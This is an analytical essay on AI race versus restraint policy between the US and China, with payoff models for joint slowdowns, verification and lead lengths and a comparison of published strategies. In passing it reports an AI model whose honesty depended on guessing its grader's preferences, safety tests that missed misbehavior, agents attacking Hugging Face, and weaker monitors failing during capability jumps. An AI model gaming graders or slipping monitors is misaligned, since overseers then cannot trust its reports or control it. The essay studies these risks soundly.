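With good evidence, the brakes are worth building if the burden of building them is at most 2.6. With poor evidence, that limit falls to 0.4, and the record of 2026 suggests that the evidence will be patchy. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed serious misbehavior, and o3's honesty late in training depended on its estimate of its grader's preferences. If warnings are likely to come too late, a government has to choose between racing and restraint based on what it already knows.

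The example also assumes that a government with brakes uses them when, and only when, the evidence calls for it. Officials might use them too readily because they have the power to, or find that companies have become too influential to stop.

### How restraint can do harm

The harm that worries Carlsmith most is concentrated power, especially under an international agreement. Within one country, a regulator can approve a company's next model without running an AI project itself. Rival countries have no such neutral regulator. If the United States had to show an international body how its next model worked, it would assume that China would soon have the details, and China would assume the same about the United States. The countries could merge their work into a single project, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules. Either would leave very few people in charge of the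 most powerful AI.

Restraint can also cause a backlash. If people make sacrifices for a pause and nothing bad happens, they may refuse the next one, even if the first pause is why nothing happened. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where it would get less outside scrutiny, and that a recession during a pause could make countries more hostile to each other.

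AI capabilities could jump suddenly when the limits end. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years, but researchers keep improving their methods sixfold a year. When the ban ends, the same chips can do 36 times as much, and companies could skip several generations of models that society would otherwise have had time to get used to. Lifting the limits in stages would soften the jump if everyone complied.

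The opposite danger is that the limits never end. Bostrom points out that the people in charge of a pause may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, and that when the agreed date arrives, their successors may do the same. Competition would normally prevent this, so the danger is greatest under a single worldwide authority.

These harms vary a lot with the kind of pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause until a rival catches up, because that needs no new authority and ends by itself. Such a pause by Anthropic or OpenAI would have lasted less than a month in late 2026. An international ban could last for years, but it would need the most enforcement and would be the hardest to end.

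## Which combinations of premises favor restraint, and which favor racing?

How much restraint makes sense depends on several premises at once. Here are six combinations, with the policy that each one supports:

| Case | Premises | Policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint slowdown** | Extra time would lower a serious risk, the rival answers restraint with restraint, and each side can check the other | Slow down together | Both sides are safer and neither falls behind |
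| **Long lead** | The risk is the same and the rival won't slow down, but the leader is far ahead | The leader slows down alone | It can spend time on safety and still be first |
| **Short lead** | The same, but the leader is only months ahead | Spend the part of the lead that is certain, and try to reach one of the two cases above | Racing and stopping are both dangerous |
| **Decisive prize** | Alignment is easy, being first is decisive and the rival is hostile | Race, with safeguards against abuse at home | Haste adds little danger, and losing could be permanent |
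| **Ordinary competition** | Alignment is easy and being first isn't decisive | Neither race nor hold back, and apply normal safety rules | Haste and second place both cost little |
| **Easy attacks** | AI favors attackers, and new capabilities spread fast | Hold back dangerous models and slow the frontier jointly while defenders make repairs | Each new model soon arms attackers, whoever built it |

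Only one of the six cases supports an all-out race, but the cases aren't equally likely, so the count is weak evidence of how often racing is right. The easy-attacks case can overlap with any of the others. If alignment is out of reach for decades, a temporary slowdown won't solve the problem in any of the cases.

### How much trust does a joint slowdown need?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a joint slowdown in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments would trace existing chips through customer records, move them to data centers that both sides can audit, and control where new chips go. The project's forecasters think these steps would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the proposal in July, and Scott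 Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarizes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

We can use an example of our own to see how much trust such a deal needs. It uses the payoffs we worked out from Carlsmith's extinction risks, where an American victory is worth 1, a Chinese victory is worth *v* and extinction is worth 0. These are the expected payoffs for the United States:

| | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0.2 |
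|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.675 | 0.54 |
| The US holds back and China races | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| The US races and China holds back | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Let *a* be the probability that China keeps the deal. When *v* is 0.5, restraint gains the United States 0.175 if China keeps the deal and loses it 0.15 if China cheats. Restraint is therefore better when 0.175*a* is more than 0.15(1 − *a*), or when *a* is above about 46%. When *v* is 0.2, the gain falls to 0.04 and the loss rises to 0.21, so *a* has to be above 84%.

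Suppose inspectors catch 80% of cheating early enough for the United States to resume racing and end up no worse off than if it had raced from the start. Then only one case of cheating in five causes the loss of 0.21. The required trust falls from 84% to about 51% when *v* is 0.2, and from 46% to about 15% when *v* is 0.5.

So verification can replace trust. The next table shows how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

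| Chance that China keeps the deal | Cheating that inspectors must catch in time if *v* = 0.5 | If *v* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 98% |
| 30% | 50% | 92% |
| 50% | none | 81% |
| 70% | none | 56% |
| 90% | none | none |

The response to a caught cheat matters even more. If the United States could stop the secret project and restore mutual restraint, it would get 0.54 instead of 0.29 when *v* is 0.2. Restraint would then be better even if China was certain to cheat, as long as inspectors caught at least 46% of the attempts. This assumes that stopping the project doesn't start a war. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan with four principles, one of which is similar: if the deal collapses, the computing power built under it gets destroyed, for example through kill switches that the rival controls.

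Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that every verification system requires some trust. Each government would have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, whoever settles disputes, and the other government's first declaration of its chips. He also argues that monitoring gives a government no reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders or its relative power change.

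Needing some trust doesn't rule out a deal, since checks in the example only have to reduce the trust required. Friedman's point about staying in the deal is harder to answer. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal falls apart. In 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the related problem that the plan explains how to watch the chips but has no real procedure for making decisions.

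The hidden chips are another reason not to wait too long. If a secret project kept improving its methods sixfold a year, 1.5% of today's chips could do what all of them do now after little more than two years. However, the AI Futures Project's forecasters think a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Progress may be slower partly because researchers need computing power for experiments, and Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly if a pause leaves them with less of it. How much more slowly is one of the main uncertainties about this case.

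On its blog, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would win at less than 10% in its scenario, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worth it. A reader replied that China might join and cheat anyway, because the deal slows the United States whether or not the secret project succeeds. That's a good objection if the penalty for getting caught is small, but China would be risking much more if the penalty were losing the computing power built under the deal.

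### A short lead

The short-lead case needs the most care because it is probably closest to the American position if China won't slow down. Public estimates put American models four to seven months ahead, and the events of 2026 make it less likely that alignment is easy. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) treats a lead of two to nine months as very different from a lead of one to three years.

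A supplement to *AI 2040*, summarized in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, advises a responsible company on how to use a lead of one to 12 months. The company should keep going until its AI could automate both AI research and safety research, then pause and spend most of its lead making that AI trustworthy. It would then hand the AI control of further development, keeping some of the lead in reserve because the AI will also need time to work safely. The supplement describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome even if the company does all this.

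The leader doesn't know exactly how long its lead is. Suppose it could be three, five or seven months, with equal probability. If the leader builds superintelligence immediately, the risk of extinction is 50%, and each month of pause lowers that by three percentage points. If the pause outlasts the lead, the rival builds it first, with a 60% risk of extinction. Let *v* be 0.5.

| Length of pause | Chance of still being first | Risk if still first | Expected value |
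|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Two months | 100% | 44% | **0.56** |
| Four months | 67% | 38% | 0.48 |
| Six months | 33% | 32% | 0.36 |

The best choice is to pause for two months, although the lead averages five. A leader that knew how long its lead was could pause for two, four or six months accordingly, which would raise the average value to 0.62. Better information about the rival therefore helps about as much here as two extra months of safety work. But neither course is safe, because even the best policy in the table leaves a 44% risk of extinction.

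The leader could also drop out of the race and give its safety research to whoever stays in. The supplement calls this "self immolation" and suggests that people may later see it as the obviously right choice, but that chief executives probably wouldn't allow it. In the example, dropping out is worse when *v* is 0.5, even if the research made the rival's AI perfectly safe. Between two American companies, *v* might be more like 0.9. Dropping out would then be better if the research cut the rival's risk from 60% to below 38%. So the argument for dropping out is much stronger for a company whose main rival is American than for the United States as a whole.

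A leader can slow down and keep almost all of its lead if the rival mainly advances by copying leaked models and methods, because a slower leader leaks less progress. The supplement suggests that American companies in that position might match the pace China would manage on its own, though they would need to know what that pace is.

Since no choice in this case is good, it's worth a lot of effort to get out of it. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* (2026) recommends tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, so that by 2028 democracies have a commanding lead rather than a neck-and-neck race. That would move us toward the long-lead case, and work on verification toward a joint slowdown. The two can conflict, because tighter controls may make China less willing to agree to a slowdown. A longer lead also reduces the danger only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and the supplement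 predicts that companies will tend to increase capabilities too quickly.

### What short timelines change

Short timelines affect several of these premises. If AGI is one year away and monitoring technology takes two, the checks in the compliance example come too late. The United States would then need 84% trust instead of 51% when *v* is 0.2. Short timelines also give researchers less time to learn how to align AI, but they give China less time to catch up or to build its own advanced chips.

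Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. The table combines rough estimates from two Forethought researchers. The last two rows show how good they expect the future to be if AI doesn't take over, relative to the 2035 scenario.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US wins the race, not China | 95% | 80% | 50% |
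| Some country gains a decisive strategic advantage | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| A coup in the US, if it dominates | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Value of the future, one researcher | 78% | 100% | 52% |
| Value of the future, the other | 65% | 100% | 63% |

In these estimates, the middle date is best. An early date raises the chance of an American victory, but also the chance that a few people seize power. A late date gives institutions more time to prepare, but it gives China more influence, which the researchers count as a large drawback. They admit that they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

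Forethought also thinks an AI takeover is more likely on short timelines. If AI is easy to improve, AGI arrives sooner and progress afterward is faster too, so people have less time to react. Methods that use weaker, trusted models to watch stronger ones also work less well when capabilities jump. On the other hand, short timelines make it more likely that superintelligence will be the same kind of AI as today's models, which learn from human writing and so may be easier to teach human values than some later kind of AI.

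People who debate whether short timelines are bad sometimes confuse the question of what to do if AGI is close with the question of whether to bring it closer. One argument for bringing it closer is that an early start leaves less unused computing power, so later progress is more gradual and researchers get more time with powerful models. If going faster takes away a year of preparation now but adds six months later, the gain equals the loss when the later time is twice as productive. This argument was stronger when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. If AGI is only a year or two away, little time remains in which to make up the loss.

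The forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon can lead people to opposite conclusions. For someone who worries mainly about alignment and thinks some slowdown is feasible, a nearer date makes restraint more urgent. Someone who thinks alignment is easy will mainly notice that verification isn't ready and that the United States is ahead, both of which favor racing.

### The premises affect each other

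The premises may be linked, so multiplying their separate probabilities can understate the chance that they all hold. Suppose a joint slowdown needs a serious risk that more time would reduce, a rival willing to slow down, and workable checks, and each has a 50% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all hold is 12.5%. But a rival that sees serious danger may be more willing both to slow down and to admit inspectors. If the three always went together, the chance would be 50%.

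Some premises also depend on what a country does. If *v* is 0.5 and the chance that China would keep a deal is 60%, the United States does better by holding back. But if it starts racing as a precaution, China may conclude that a deal is hopeless. Once the chance that China would keep a deal drops to 40%, racing becomes the better choice, and the precaution seems justified.

Amodei similarly argues in his November essay that the danger of AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A government that asks only whether the risk is 10% or 50% may therefore overlook how its own decision to hurry affects that risk.

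If AGI might give one side a decisive advantage, both winning the race and cheating on a deal to slow down become more attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that enforcement would then have to be very strong and perhaps respond to quite small violations. Advocates of a joint slowdown therefore have to explain why neither side would cheat.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that catastrophic misuse might become more likely if people learned that a takeover by misaligned AI was unrealistic. AI that reliably obeys its owner is useful to a dictator, so racing in the decisive-prize case should come with limits on what the winning government can do to its own citizens.

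### Measures that suit several cases

A government that doesn't know which case it's in can start with measures that help in most of them. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists four kinds: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security, though it describes the careful projects as highly controversial. A careful company at the frontier could help a lot in the short-lead case, since someone has to be first. But if a joint slowdown is possible, the company may just be another competitor that makes the slowdown harder.

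Protecting model weights is useful in almost every case. It preserves a lead, makes it harder to start a secret project with stolen models, and slows the spread of hacking skills, so advocates of both racing and restraint have reason to want it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab in the United States. If so, better security is overdue whatever else the government decides.

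Extending protection to research is more controversial. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their training methods and alignment techniques while keeping customers' use private. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that outsiders could then spot dangerous methods and get companies to stop using them. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic replied that open publication could spread an algorithm efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He would restrict such knowledge as governments restrict military research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

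A leader that publishes its research loses much of its advantage if its rival is racing, but in a joint slowdown, publishing makes cheating easier to detect. Protecting model weights is compatible with either policy.

Outside evaluation is also useful under different premises. Evaluators can warn of misalignment, check compliance with a slowdown or, in the decisive-prize case, look for secret loyalties. Their work helps most if someone has the power to act on a bad result, but that power is disputed. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a training run, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Someone who opposes that power could still support evaluators who only publish their findings.

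Work on verification doesn't slow anyone down, and even a country that intends to race may want a deal later. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a single AGI project have a team developing ways to verify international agreements, and plans for what to do if someone steals its model weights. Friedman's objections are a reason to test the technology against people trying to cheat it, since a government that trusts a faulty system may slow down while its rival doesn't. Governments would have to start early, because they can't hurry a two-year project once they want a deal.

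## Where do published AI strategies stand on these premises?

Most people who publish an AI strategy commit to one set of premises and recommend the policy that fits. They don't write for a government that is unsure which case it is in. The table below compares nine positions.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, including the people who built it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world about as gradually as electricity did, because people and institutions take decades to adopt a new technology.

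The row for the US administration combines its AI Action Plan of July 2025 with later remarks by officials. The row for Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors combines *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about an AI race, with *AI 2040*. The row for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum includes their 2026 paper with Rendall.

| Position | Timelines | Alignment | Lead | Decisive advantage | Who wins | Reciprocity | Enforcement | Policy |
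|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AGI plausible by 2027 | Unsolved but solvable | Buys time for safety | Yes | The free world must | No stable treaty in a close race | Too tempting to break out | Government-led project, tight security |
| US administration | Officials disagree | Models poorly understood, but warnings overblown | The US is ahead | Yes, according to Bessent | America must | Hard to agree while competing | Voluntary accord, no global rules | Cut regulation and win |
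| Amodei | A year or two if trends hold | Solvable with care and time | Slow down by no more than its length | Yes, over a rival years behind | Authoritarian states must not be first | Seek it as far as possible | Evaluators and law at home, verified deals abroad | Pacing, with chip controls |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Researchers anticipate superintelligence | Control could fail in an intelligence explosion | A bid for dominance invites sabotage | Yes | A monopoly for any state is destabilizing | Rests on fear, not trust | Sabotage | Deter, keep AI from rogue actors, compete |
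| Kokotajlo and co-authors | Superintelligence around 2030 without a deal | 75% risk at full speed | A few months probably aren't enough | Yes | Control by a few people is also a danger | A US-China deal is possible | Tracked chips | Joint delay to 2040 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Can't be dated, may be soon | Out of reach with present methods | No help | Yes, but for the AI | Nobody | Leaders want to survive | Monitored chips, backed by force | Worldwide halt |
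| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | AI likely to keep advancing fast | Unknown in advance, and racing hampers the research | Rivals could steal the models | Doubtful | Argue from national self-interest | Can be encouraged | Must be strong if AGI is decisive | Cooperation, perhaps deterrence |
| Carlsmith | Restraint matters most near transformative AI | Maybe hard, but AI could help | Can buy time, perhaps not much | The winner shapes the world in his example | Lasting authoritarianism is a real danger | Possible | Easier at home than abroad | Build the brakes, keep working on alignment |
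| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades for the largest effects | Safeguards in use matter more | Know-how is already widespread | No | Fear concentrated power | Races are an ordinary problem for regulators | Limits on who builds AI are hard to enforce | Resilience |

Six of the nine strategies treat very advanced AI as decisive, yet their policies range from a national race to a worldwide halt. So this much-discussed premise doesn't determine which policy to choose.

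Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to rejecting the forecast itself. If they are right, neither a race nor a slowdown would achieve much, and governments should make society better at absorbing accidents and attacks. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before doesn't refute them, because AI companies adopt AI sooner than anyone else. The attack on Hugging Face is harder for them to explain, because they expect much of our safety to come from organizations being careful about where they deploy AI, and the agents that carried out the attack were still being tested by OpenAI.

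### Aschenbrenner against Yudkowsky and Soares

Aschenbrenner, Yudkowsky and Soares all expect superintelligence to overpower any opponent, and all three think nobody yet knows how to control it. But Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can solve that problem. He expects them to align systems slightly smarter than people, then have those systems do most of the remaining work, though he warns that things could easily go wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares don't trust that method, and they expect humanity to get only one try.

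Because of this disagreement, the two sides also differ on what a lead would achieve. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of a year or two, partly so that it can be careful at the most dangerous moment. Yudkowsky and Soares think a lead only determines which country builds the machine that kills everyone.

If a world without AGI is worth 0.3, as assumed earlier, and the United States is certain to win a race, then racing beats a worldwide halt when the chance of keeping control is above 30%. Aschenbrenner would presumably put that chance well above 30%, and Yudkowsky and Soares would put it near zero. They could therefore agree about China and timing and still recommend opposite policies.

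Their views on alignment also affect what they think of treaties. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty unrealistic in a close race, because each side would be tempted to break it and seize the advantage. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a government that understands the danger would not be tempted, since cheating would kill its own people too. But this would prevent cheating only if every government able to cheat understood the danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, don't assume that all of them will. They make verification central because the parties don't trust each other.

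### Carlsmith against the US administration

The administration has mixed views of the danger. The Action Plan says that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends research on interpreting and controlling AI. Trump and his allies nevertheless regard the safety warnings as overblown or self-serving. In September, Trump said that reining in AI takes only a smart president, according to a New York Times report that Rendall and colleagues cite.

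Officials also disagree about what they are trying to win. Bessent talks as if the survival of the United States were at stake. But the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House AI czar, said winning means the world runs on American rather than Chinese technology.

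Sacks's view is a reason to sell chips to China, while Bessent's warnings are a reason to withhold them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wouldn't count a contest for market share as racing to AGI, because it has no finish line. So when the administration says America must win, it may mean either of two quite different policies.

Carlsmith takes loss of control seriously, and he asks people who dismiss it what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds. Trump's remark about a smart president is a partial answer, since it implies that the government could step in when necessary. But a president can only use powers and tools that exist, and the checks on Chinese compliance would take years to develop. Carlsmith therefore wants to develop the means to slow AI down before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

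Carlsmith and the administration also differ on whether rivals can be persuaded to cooperate. He warns that a country which assumes its rival will race may cause it to race. Transformer gives a possible example. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

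That is only one conversation, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing makes decisions. The administration can also reply that its talk of winning didn't stop China from agreeing to an incident channel, though China would give up much more by slowing down.

Carlsmith worries about giving ground to authoritarian governments, so his position isn't simply the reverse of the administration's. He also accepts that new evidence could make the available kinds of restraint a bad idea even if a significant risk of misalignment remains. Strong evidence that China would cheat, for example, should move him toward the administration's policy, though it wouldn't show that the dangers are overblown.

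### How Amodei changed his mind

In October 2024, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. Authoritarian countries could then become democratic and share in the benefits, or face a coalition with a superior military. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that this strategy was against America's security interests, because only the machines would win an AGI race between the United States and China.

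Anthropic kept to the strategy for almost two years. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei complained that some of the loudest voices on AI risk in 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz read that essay as essentially a commitment to racing, since Amodei wrote that others would go ahead regardless.

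By June Amodei wanted binding rules. He proposed letting the government block the release of a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe plane. He accepted that stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but he didn't want to propose them before the evidence justified them. Three months later he asked the industry to slow the development of new capabilities.

Amodei's reasons for the change are the recent acceleration of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. He also thinks extra time is worth more now than in 2023, because researchers can learn more from today's models.

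He therefore changed his view on two premises, how quickly capabilities might outrun safety work and how much a delay would help. He didn't move his expected date for powerful AI earlier. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and in June 2026 he thought it likely if existing trends continued for another year or two.

A change in the value of time can reverse a recommendation by itself. Suppose someone puts the risk of racing at 25% and values a shared order at 0.9. In the earlier break-even table, a slowdown that leaves nine-tenths of the risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above 53%, so this person would race. If new research opportunities mean that a slowdown would leave only half of the risk, the threshold falls to 18% and the same person would hold back. Nothing about China has changed. (The table assumes that China also slows down, but a slowdown that fits within the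 American lead has a similar effect, since China doesn't get ahead.)

Most of Amodei's other premises have not changed. He still expects AI to be the main source of national power and still wants to deny China advanced chips. In November he wrote that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also wrote that AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

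He still wants a lead over China. In 2024 he wanted it for military superiority and bargaining power, but he would now give up part of it for safety. According to Bauschard, he thinks the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

Leavy (2026) sides with Trump against the proposal in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The title is partly fair, because even a slowdown shorter than the American lead would narrow the gap. But such a slowdown would let China overtake the United States only if American companies misjudged their lead. That is a real danger, since estimates of the lead vary by months and Amodei wants a year or two.

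Amodei's confidence about alignment is harder to defend. He writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe it, because Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to improve the industry's behavior makes no sense otherwise. If the premise is wrong, a year or two of delay may change little, and Amodei's promise would require Anthropic to stop.

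### What authors leave out

Advocates of racing seldom say how much haste would increase the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that many of them accept that AGI could escape human control. A popular answer, especially among AI companies, is that developers should solve alignment first and then build only aligned systems. This plan assumes that the leader will have time to wait for a solution, which it may not have in a close race.

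Advocates of restraint are often just as vague about how much a delay would reduce the danger. Kokotajlo's group and Carlsmith give rough figures, but Amodei gives none.

Published strategies also tend to skip the steps between having a better model and dominating another country. Bauschard objects that Amodei goes straight from China's authoritarian government and possible lead in AI to the conclusion that China could dominate democracies. Drones, for example, require minerals, factories and trained military units as well as a good model.

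Bauschard also asks how China would react to the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Treating a longer American lead purely as a margin of safety ignores reactions like this, around which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build their strategy.

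Many people in Washington also assume that China is racing to AGI. Transformer points out that China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Rendall and colleagues conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, so the assumption has some basis, but anyone who relies on it should say whether they mean the companies or the state.

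People who want a halt rarely explain in enough detail how it would end. Scher and colleagues would keep theirs in place until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Somebody would have to judge when that is, and the countries that had fallen behind might disagree with the leader. *AI 2040* at least names a year, though no one can know that the research will be finished by then.

### Do companies' interests shape their premises?

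AI companies have used the idea of a race with China to seek government money and argue against restrictions. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to match it. One official later concluded the warning was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

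People have since used the argument in many disputes over regulation. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests, would let China take the lead. In its comments on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used competition with China to argue for looser copyright rules on training data. National survival probably doesn't depend on all of these policies.

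Some of the people in the table also stood to gain. When Wang ran a newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War", his company, Scale AI, had military contracts. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, which reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centers, according to Transformer. Krishnan used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Sacks has invested in several AI companies.

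Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same fear of China. Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic says America wins by withholding them. Each policy suits the company that recommends it, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. This suggests that a company's interests influence the policy it recommends at least as much as whether it believes America is in a race.

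Calls for restraint also face the charge of self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also argues that outside evaluators can't replace regulators, because bank supervisors matter only when a government can impose serious penalties. A slowdown could also benefit whichever company is ahead when it begins. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to tell investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion.

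Amodei says Anthropic can improve the industry's behavior more effectively if it is the leading company. This premise is particularly convenient because it gives Anthropic a moral reason to do what its investors would want anyway. He admits that leading also speeds up the field, and that the strategy works to some extent when Anthropic isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place.

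Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to do what it thought was right. Some evidence supports this. In 2025 the company stopped serving majority Chinese-owned businesses anywhere in the world, which Chhabra said no other frontier AI company had done. But that policy also made it harder for Chinese rivals to learn from Anthropic's models. The delay to its next pretraining run is better evidence, because Anthropic loses time against OpenAI as well. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but not always.

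Some of the people raising the alarm have little to gain from it. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who wrote after resigning from Anthropic that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

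How much a claim should move us depends on whether its author would have made it even if it were false. Suppose we think a claim is 50% likely to be true. If a company would make it 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, hearing it raises our estimate only to 53%. If an employee would make an embarrassing claim 60% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, our estimate rises to 86%. An employee can be sincere but mistaken, so sincerity is mainly a reason to think the claim isn't marketing.

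The critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic that also funded think tanks involved in the Biden administration's AI policy. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, though he writes in a personal capacity. Ignoring everyone with a stake in the outcome would exclude most of the people who have seen the strongest models.

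Outsiders can check some of these premises more easily than others. Epoch AI can test American and Chinese models once they are public, so nobody has to take a company's word for the lead in public models. It is much harder to verify how much AI is speeding up research inside the companies. METR needed internal data to estimate this at Anthropic, and because of the company's redactions, the public has to trust an interested party on one of the two developments that changed Amodei's mind.
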